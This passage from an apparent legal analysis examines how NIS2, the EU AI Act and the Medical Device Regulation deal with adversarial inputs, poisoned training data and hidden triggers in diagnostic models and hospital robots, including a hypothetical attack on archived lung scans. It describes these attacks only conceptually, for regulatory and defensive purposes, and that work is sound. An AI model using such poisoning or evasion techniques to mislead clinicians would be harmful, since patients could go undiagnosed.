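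A model with a hidden trigger has arguably already lost its integrity, so a hospital that stores it has an incident even before the model gives a wrong answer. This view is more useful for patients, since it could require the hospital to send a report as soon as it learns of the poisoning and recognises the danger. One could also argue that there is no incident until the model gives a wrong answer, because nothing has yet compromised the hospital's data or services. The hospital might then have to wait to report until the model had misled a doctor.

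The duty to take precautions is much clearer than for the pattern on the wall, because Article 21(3) already requires the hospital to consider how securely each supplier develops its products. For a machine-learning model, this should include where the training data came from and who could change them. The hospital could also require the supplier to report any tampering, and compare each new version of the model with the last on the same scans.

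A supplier of diagnostic software is normally a manufacturer of medical devices, and if it is large enough for NIS2 to apply, it must protect the computers on which it trains its models. If it discovered the poisoning, it would probably have to report a significant incident, because the model could harm patients in every hospital that uses it. It would also have to warn those hospitals "where appropriate" (Article 23(1)) if they count as recipients of its services. A hospital that bought a model outright may not be a recipient, so a contractual duty to warn would be safer.

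### Whether neutral wording is enough

Ludvigsen and colleagues consider NIS1 relevant to adversarial attacks, a term they use broadly, because it was meant to establish the means of protecting against them, even though it does not mention them by name. NIS1 covered a ransomware attack on a hospital without calling it adversarial, so the absence of the word alone does not mean that a directive excludes adversarial patches or poisoned data.

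The same is true of NIS2, whose definitions refer to events and their effects and do not list techniques. This is an advantage because a list written in 2016 would probably have left out attacks on robot control models, which hardly existed then. Ludvigsen (2024), in *Mutual Influences of Cybersecurity and Law*, similarly concludes that the law needs flexibility to function as technology changes. Article 25 of NIS2 also requires member states to encourage security standards without favouring any particular technology.

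But Ludvigsen and colleagues also criticise national rules for not being specific enough about technology, and adversarial inputs are a good example. A hospital's security team knows what to do about weak passwords, but nothing in the words "appropriate and proportionate" indicates that it should also check whether a sticker can stop a robot. Recitals 51 and 89 of NIS2 mention AI only as a tool for improving security, not as something that may itself need protection. Article 15 of the AI Act, by contrast, names both adversarial inputs and poisoning.

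General wording is also difficult to enforce. To fine the hospital, an authority would have to show that a careful hospital would have taken a particular measure. The hospital could answer that simple filters do not work, that better defences are still at the research stage, and that it has no access to the model's parameters. It would have a weaker excuse if it had never asked its supplier about the risk. ENISA's 2021 report *Securing Machine Learning Algorithms* describes evasion (the use of adversarial inputs) and poisoning, and suggests defences, including adversarial training. The report is not binding, and no NIS2 authority is known to test hospitals' models with adversarial inputs.

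The European Commission could settle much of this without changing the directive, by adopting detailed rules for hospitals under Article 21(5). These rules could require suppliers' test results for any model that controls a machine or helps with a diagnosis. Until then, a member state can impose the requirement itself. Amendments proposed in January 2026 could remove that option once EU rules for hospitals exist.

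## The AI Act's duty to resist adversarial attacks

Unlike NIS2, the AI Act names adversarial inputs and poisoned training data. Article 15(5) requires AI systems that the Act classes as "high-risk" to resist such attacks and places this duty on the company that supplies the system. The duty does not apply yet because the EU postponed it in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The deadline for medical devices is now August 2028, but a separate reform could stop the article from applying to them directly before then.

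### What Article 15(5) requires

According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 15*, a high-risk system must resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the defences must cover:

- data poisoning
- model poisoning, which corrupts a ready-made component that the developer builds on
- adversarial examples, also called model evasion
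- confidentiality attacks, for example to find out whether a certain patient's scan was in the training data
- flaws in the model, a term the Act leaves undefined.

This duty applies even when nobody breaks into a network. For example, a visitor who sticks a printed pattern to a wall to mislead a robot is trying to change its output by exploiting a weakness, whether or not the result is an "incident" under NIS2. The wording fits insiders less well, because a doctor who alters a scan so that an insurer's model approves an operation may be an authorised user of the image.

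The duty falls on the provider, which is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it under their own name (Articles 3(3) and 16). A hospital can become the provider if it puts its name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies it (Article 25(1)), perhaps by retraining a tumour model in a way the supplier had not planned. The original supplier must then normally help the hospital, including by disclosing the model's known failure modes.

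#### How much is "appropriate"

*AI contracts*, by the law firm Lewis Silkin, sees an element of proportionality in the article because the defences must suit the circumstances and the risks. A company that trains a model on scans from two hospitals it knows well needs fewer checks for poisoned data than one that collects images from the internet. Article 8(1) also takes account of the state of the art. Since no known defence stops every adversarial input, a provider does not have to make its model immune, but the provider would struggle to justify ignoring an attack that researchers have repeatedly used against models of the same type.

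#### What evidence the provider must hold

The provider must describe its cybersecurity measures in the technical documentation, include signed and dated test reports (Article 11 and Annex IV), and keep these records for ten years (Article 18). Smaller companies may use a simplified form. Fraunhofer FOKUS's undated checklist, *Article 15*, also includes a check for records of robustness and cybersecurity tests, but it has no legal force.

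The tests have to include deliberate attacks. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that a model's outputs can change unexpectedly for adversarial or non-adversarial reasons. Article 15 covers ordinary errors and faults in paragraph 4 and attacks in paragraph 5. Evidence that a system can handle one is poor evidence that it can handle the other. Jin's team found that surgical models that withstood random noise failed under calculated changes.

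Hospitals will also benefit from this evidence, because the instructions for use must state the level of robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested, and any foreseeable circumstances that could reduce it (Article 13(3)). Hospitals are already expected to assess their suppliers' security under NIS2, but it does not oblige suppliers to give them such test results.

### Which systems are high-risk

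Article 6(1) sets two conditions for AI in regulated products. The AI must be a product covered by one of the laws listed in Annex I of the Act, or a safety component of such a product. That law must also require an independent body to assess the product.

Under the MDR, the second condition depends on the device's risk class. Manufacturers can themselves certify most devices in class I, the lowest class. Devices in classes IIa, IIb and III need a notified body, an organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. Software that provides information for diagnosis is normally in class IIa or higher, so a model that finds tumours is high-risk.

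A surgical robot also needs assessment by a notified body, but that does not make all the AI inside it high-risk. The Omnibus narrowed the definition of a safety component to AI that is meant to prevent harm or whose failure would endanger people or property (Article 3(14)). AI that steers the instrument clearly qualifies, but a program that only predicts when the robot will need a new motor probably doesn't, unless a wrong prediction could endanger a patient.

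Delivery robots come under different rules, because the Omnibus moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A of Annex I to Section B. Most of the AI Act, including Article 15, does not apply directly to products in Section B. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. These will cover only high-risk robots, such as one that relies on self-evolving machine learning to avoid hitting people. They will probably not cover a robot if a conventional sensor stops it and the AI only chooses the route. Under Article 6(1c), a robot cannot become high-risk merely because its radio needs an independent check for interference.

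| | AI-guided surgical robot | Tumour model | Delivery robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk? | Yes, if the AI's failure could hurt the patient | Yes | Only if the AI has a safety role and the robot needs independent assessment |
| Source of the duty to resist attacks | Article 15 | Article 15 | Future rules in the Machinery Regulation |
| Start date | 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028 | By 2 August 2028 |
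| Does the hospital have duties as a user? | Yes | Yes | No |

The last row follows from the fact that the Commission has to carry over the requirements for the AI system and certain duties of its provider, but not Article 26, which contains users' duties. The hospital's security duties for a delivery robot will therefore come mainly from NIS2.

Annex III of the Act lists further high-risk uses that do not depend on product law. They include emergency patient triage and AI safety components in the supply of electricity and heat, so the kind of plant that attackers hit in Poland could use high-risk AI.

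### The dates after the Digital Omnibus

The high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (Article 113). The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. The EU delayed them mainly because the technical standards were late and many states had not set up their authorities.

Systems already on the market are exempt unless their design changes significantly (Article 111(2)). Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* points out that the exemption covers a whole type and model. If a manufacturer sells its first tumour model of a certain design in July 2028, it can keep selling that design for years without meeting Article 15. The Cyber Resilience Act is stricter because its date applies to each individual product.

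This could discourage improvements. Retraining an old model to resist adversarial inputs might count as a "significant" change, and the manufacturer would then have to meet all the high-risk requirements. The Omnibus does not specify whether retraining is such a change.

Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whatever their age. It is unclear whether a city-owned hospital company counts as a public authority for this purpose. If it does, the manufacturer would have to bring the hospital's old models up to standard, while a private clinic could keep using the same models unchanged.

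Until 2028, the security of AI in a medical device depends mainly on the MDR, although some parts of the AI Act already apply. Providers and users must support their staff's understanding of AI (Article 4), which a hospital could do by teaching radiologists that a scan may be false. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must carry out adversarial testing (Article 55), but this is meant to find large-scale risks to society. So a company that builds a diagnostic tool on such a model cannot assume that anyone has tested the model with altered X-rays.

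### Standards and guidance

A harmonised standard is a technical standard that the EU recognises by publishing its reference in the Official Journal. A provider that follows one is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting one on the cybersecurity of AI systems, prEN 18282. The standards for the AI Act were still to come in July 2026, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). Without them, each provider has to persuade its notified body that the tests it has chosen are good enough.

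Article 42(3) creates another presumption for high-risk systems that meet the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements, but it helps little here because the Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices and Article 15 of the AI Act does not apply directly to delivery robots.

The main guidance for devices covered by both the MDR and the AI Act is MDCG 2025-6, a set of questions and answers that the Medical Device Coordination Group and the EU's AI Board published in June 2025. The two bodies treat the laws as complementary and expect manufacturers to combine the paperwork. A manufacturer can therefore add its tests with adversarial inputs to the file it already prepares for the MDR, and the same notified body can assess both. The guidance is not binding, and its dates are no longer correct because it predates the Omnibus. The Commission must publish further guidelines on combining the two sets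 of rules by 1 August 2027.

### Whether medical devices will leave Article 15

The Commission's proposal to revise the MDR, COM(2025) 1023 of 16 December 2025, would move medical devices from Section A to Section B. Article 15 would then no longer apply to them directly. The Omnibus has since made this change for machinery but not for medical devices, whose move now depends on the MDR reform.

*Medizinprodukte*, a statement by the German testing association TÜV-Verband, says the Council adopted its position on the reform on 8 December 2026. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee's amendments largely keep the Commission's text. Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a final version.

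Supporters of the move want manufacturers to deal with one law instead of two. Speakers at an industry conference in Barcelona called for a more streamlined framework for AI in healthcare products, according to RAPS's *Experts call for streamlined EU AI framework, urge greater literacy*. EANM's *Proposal for a Revision of the Medical Device Regulation* (2026), a paper by Europe's nuclear medicine association, calls certification too complex, slow and expensive, particularly for software. But that complaint is about the MDR itself, so leaving the AI Act would not solve it.

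In *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (September 2026), TÜV-Verband opposes an exit from the AI Act and says that the Council's position would create safety gaps through fewer independent tests and weaker AI requirements. Its members earn money from such tests, but the objection has merit because the MDR requires information security in general terms and does not name adversarial inputs or poisoning. Recital 37 of the Omnibus also says that the AI Act complements product laws by covering AI-specific risks, including attacks, without duplicating those laws.

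Moving medical devices would do little harm if the MDR had to adopt the requirements of Article 15(5) by a fixed date, as the Machinery Regulation must. Without that deadline, a delivery robot might have clearer protection against a misleading poster than a surgical robot. Hospitals would probably also lose their duties as users unless the MDR adopted those.

Trevino notes in *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform* that the reform would also relax the classification rules for certain devices. Any diagnostic software that dropped to class I would no longer need a notified body, so it would stop being high-risk even if medical devices stayed in Section A.

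Even without the reform, the Commission can limit how Articles 9 to 15 apply to products covered by sector-specific law that gives equivalent protection, and it must adopt rules on this by 2 August 2027 (Article 2(13)). As currently worded, the MDR is hard to regard as equivalent to Article 15(5).

### The hospital's duties as a deployer

The AI Act calls an organisation that uses an AI system a deployer. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, the hospital with 600 staff must use its tumour model as instructed, have competent people oversee it and monitor how it works. If the hospital has reason to think the model presents a risk even when staff use it correctly, it must tell the provider and the authority and stop using the model.

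The hospital must also keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the model's purpose, and for at least six months. For cancer scans, it should keep them longer than six months, because if a patient's next scan is a year later, the logs needed to explain a missed tumour may already be gone.

These duties apply in addition to those in NIS2 (Article 26(3)), so the hospital must protect the scan archive even if the instructions do not mention its security. The maximum fine under the AI Act is normally €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but for companies up to small mid-cap size the lower figure applies (Article 99). A private hospital with 600 staff and a turnover of €90 million would face a fine of at most €2.7 million under the AI Act, compared with a NIS2 maximum of at least €10 million.

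#### Serious incidents

The European Commission's *Article 73* requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents within 15 days, or 10 if someone dies. The limit is two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the reports partly as an early warning system that lets authorities spot harmful patterns.

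Providers of medical devices are largely exempt from reporting under Article 73. They must report an incident under that article only if it breaches EU law that protects fundamental rights (Article 73(10)), for example if a model discriminates against a group of patients. They report injuries under the MDR. The hospital's position is less clear, because Article 26(5) requires deployers to inform the provider and the authority of any serious incident and does not repeat the exemption. Read literally, it would require the hospital to report an injury to the AI authority even though the provider need not. It would be safer for the hospital to report until the Commission clarifies the point.

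artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026 as the date the reporting duty took effect. In practice it has little to apply to, because the rules that define a high-risk system start later.

### Altered scans under both laws

Suppose that in March 2029 an intruder alters 40 lung scans in the hospital's archive, and the hospital's tumour-detection model, a design first sold that year, misses the cancers. At 09:00 on Monday 5 March, a radiologist discovers the attack by comparing one scan with an earlier copy.

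The hospital's early warning under NIS2 is due by 09:00 on Tuesday. Its fuller NIS2 notification and its GDPR report are both due by 09:00 on Thursday. Under the AI Act, the hospital must tell the provider immediately if the missed cancers have seriously harmed a patient. It may also have to suspend the model. If the MDR's general 15-day limit applies, the manufacturer has until about 20 March to report to the device authority.

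The provider's duties under the AI Act depend on how the intruder changed the scans. If the changes were slight and a doctor can still see the tumours, the model made a mistake that Article 15(5) specifically covers. The authority could ask whether the provider had tested the model with such images and what defences it had added. Suspending the model would help, because radiologists reading the scans themselves could find the tumours.

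If the intruder erased the tumours, the model correctly found none in the altered scan. The input was still "designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", but robustness training cannot help a model detect a tumour that has been removed from the image. The provider could reasonably be expected only to check that the scan was genuine, perhaps by verifying the scanner's digital signature. Suspending the model would not help much, since the radiologists would see the same altered scans. The manufacturer might argue that its device had not malfunctioned and that it had nothing to report under the MDR. Patients' protection would then depend almost entirely on the hospital's duty under NIS2 to keep intruders out of the archive.

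### Overlapping rules

Biasin and Kamenjašević warned in 2022 that the proposals for NIS2 and the AI Act would overlap with the MDR. In their example, someone guesses the password of an anaesthesia machine and changes its settings, so that a patient receives the wrong concentration. If the machine used AI, the manufacturer might have had to report the injury under both the MDR and the AI Act, and the proposals did not make clear which took priority. They thought applying both laws would protect people best, but expected lawmakers to choose the MDR for simplicity.

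Lawmakers largely did so in Article 73(10). Patients lose little protection, because the MDR also covers events that might have led to serious harm, whereas the final AI Act covers only those that did. But if an attack on a medical model would also work on other kinds of AI, AI authorities may not hear of it.

The final texts also settled some of Biasin and Kamenjašević's complaints about definitions. The AI Act now uses the definition of "critical infrastructure" in the directive on critical entities, and it usually treats the maker of a device as the provider of the AI built into it (Article 25(3)). "Malfunctioning" is still undefined. They had suggested that NIS2 might exempt medical devices by name, but it does not, so it still overlaps with the MDR. NIS2 largely resolved their worry about the vague word "equivalent", but Article 2(13) of the AI Act raises it again by leaving the Commission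 to decide when the MDR protects patients well enough.

### What remains uncovered

Old models are the largest gap, since hospitals may still be using exempt designs in the late 2030s. Some new models will not be covered either. If a hospital develops a tumour model for its own patients, the MDR's exemption for in-house devices (Article 5(5)) means that no notified body has to assess it, so it is not high-risk under Article 6(1) of the AI Act, even if it has the same weaknesses as a commercial model. Most class I devices and many home care robots are also not high-risk. NIS2 covers the hospital's own model, but not a robot that a small care company leases to a customer at home.

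For the systems that Article 15 does cover, there is no agreed minimum level of robustness. Providers must declare their systems' accuracy (Article 15(3)), and the Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks (Article 15(2)), but the Act sets no minimum score. Even the 84 per cent accuracy that SafeMed-R1 kept under attack may be too low for a cancer clinic.

The result also depends on the attack. In Ghosh's experiments, attacks did much less damage when the pixel changes were smaller. A provider that chooses its own test can therefore make its model look safer than it is. A useful standard would specify the type of attack, the size of the changes and the acceptable error rate for each medical use. Without one, two notified bodies could reach opposite conclusions from the same test report.
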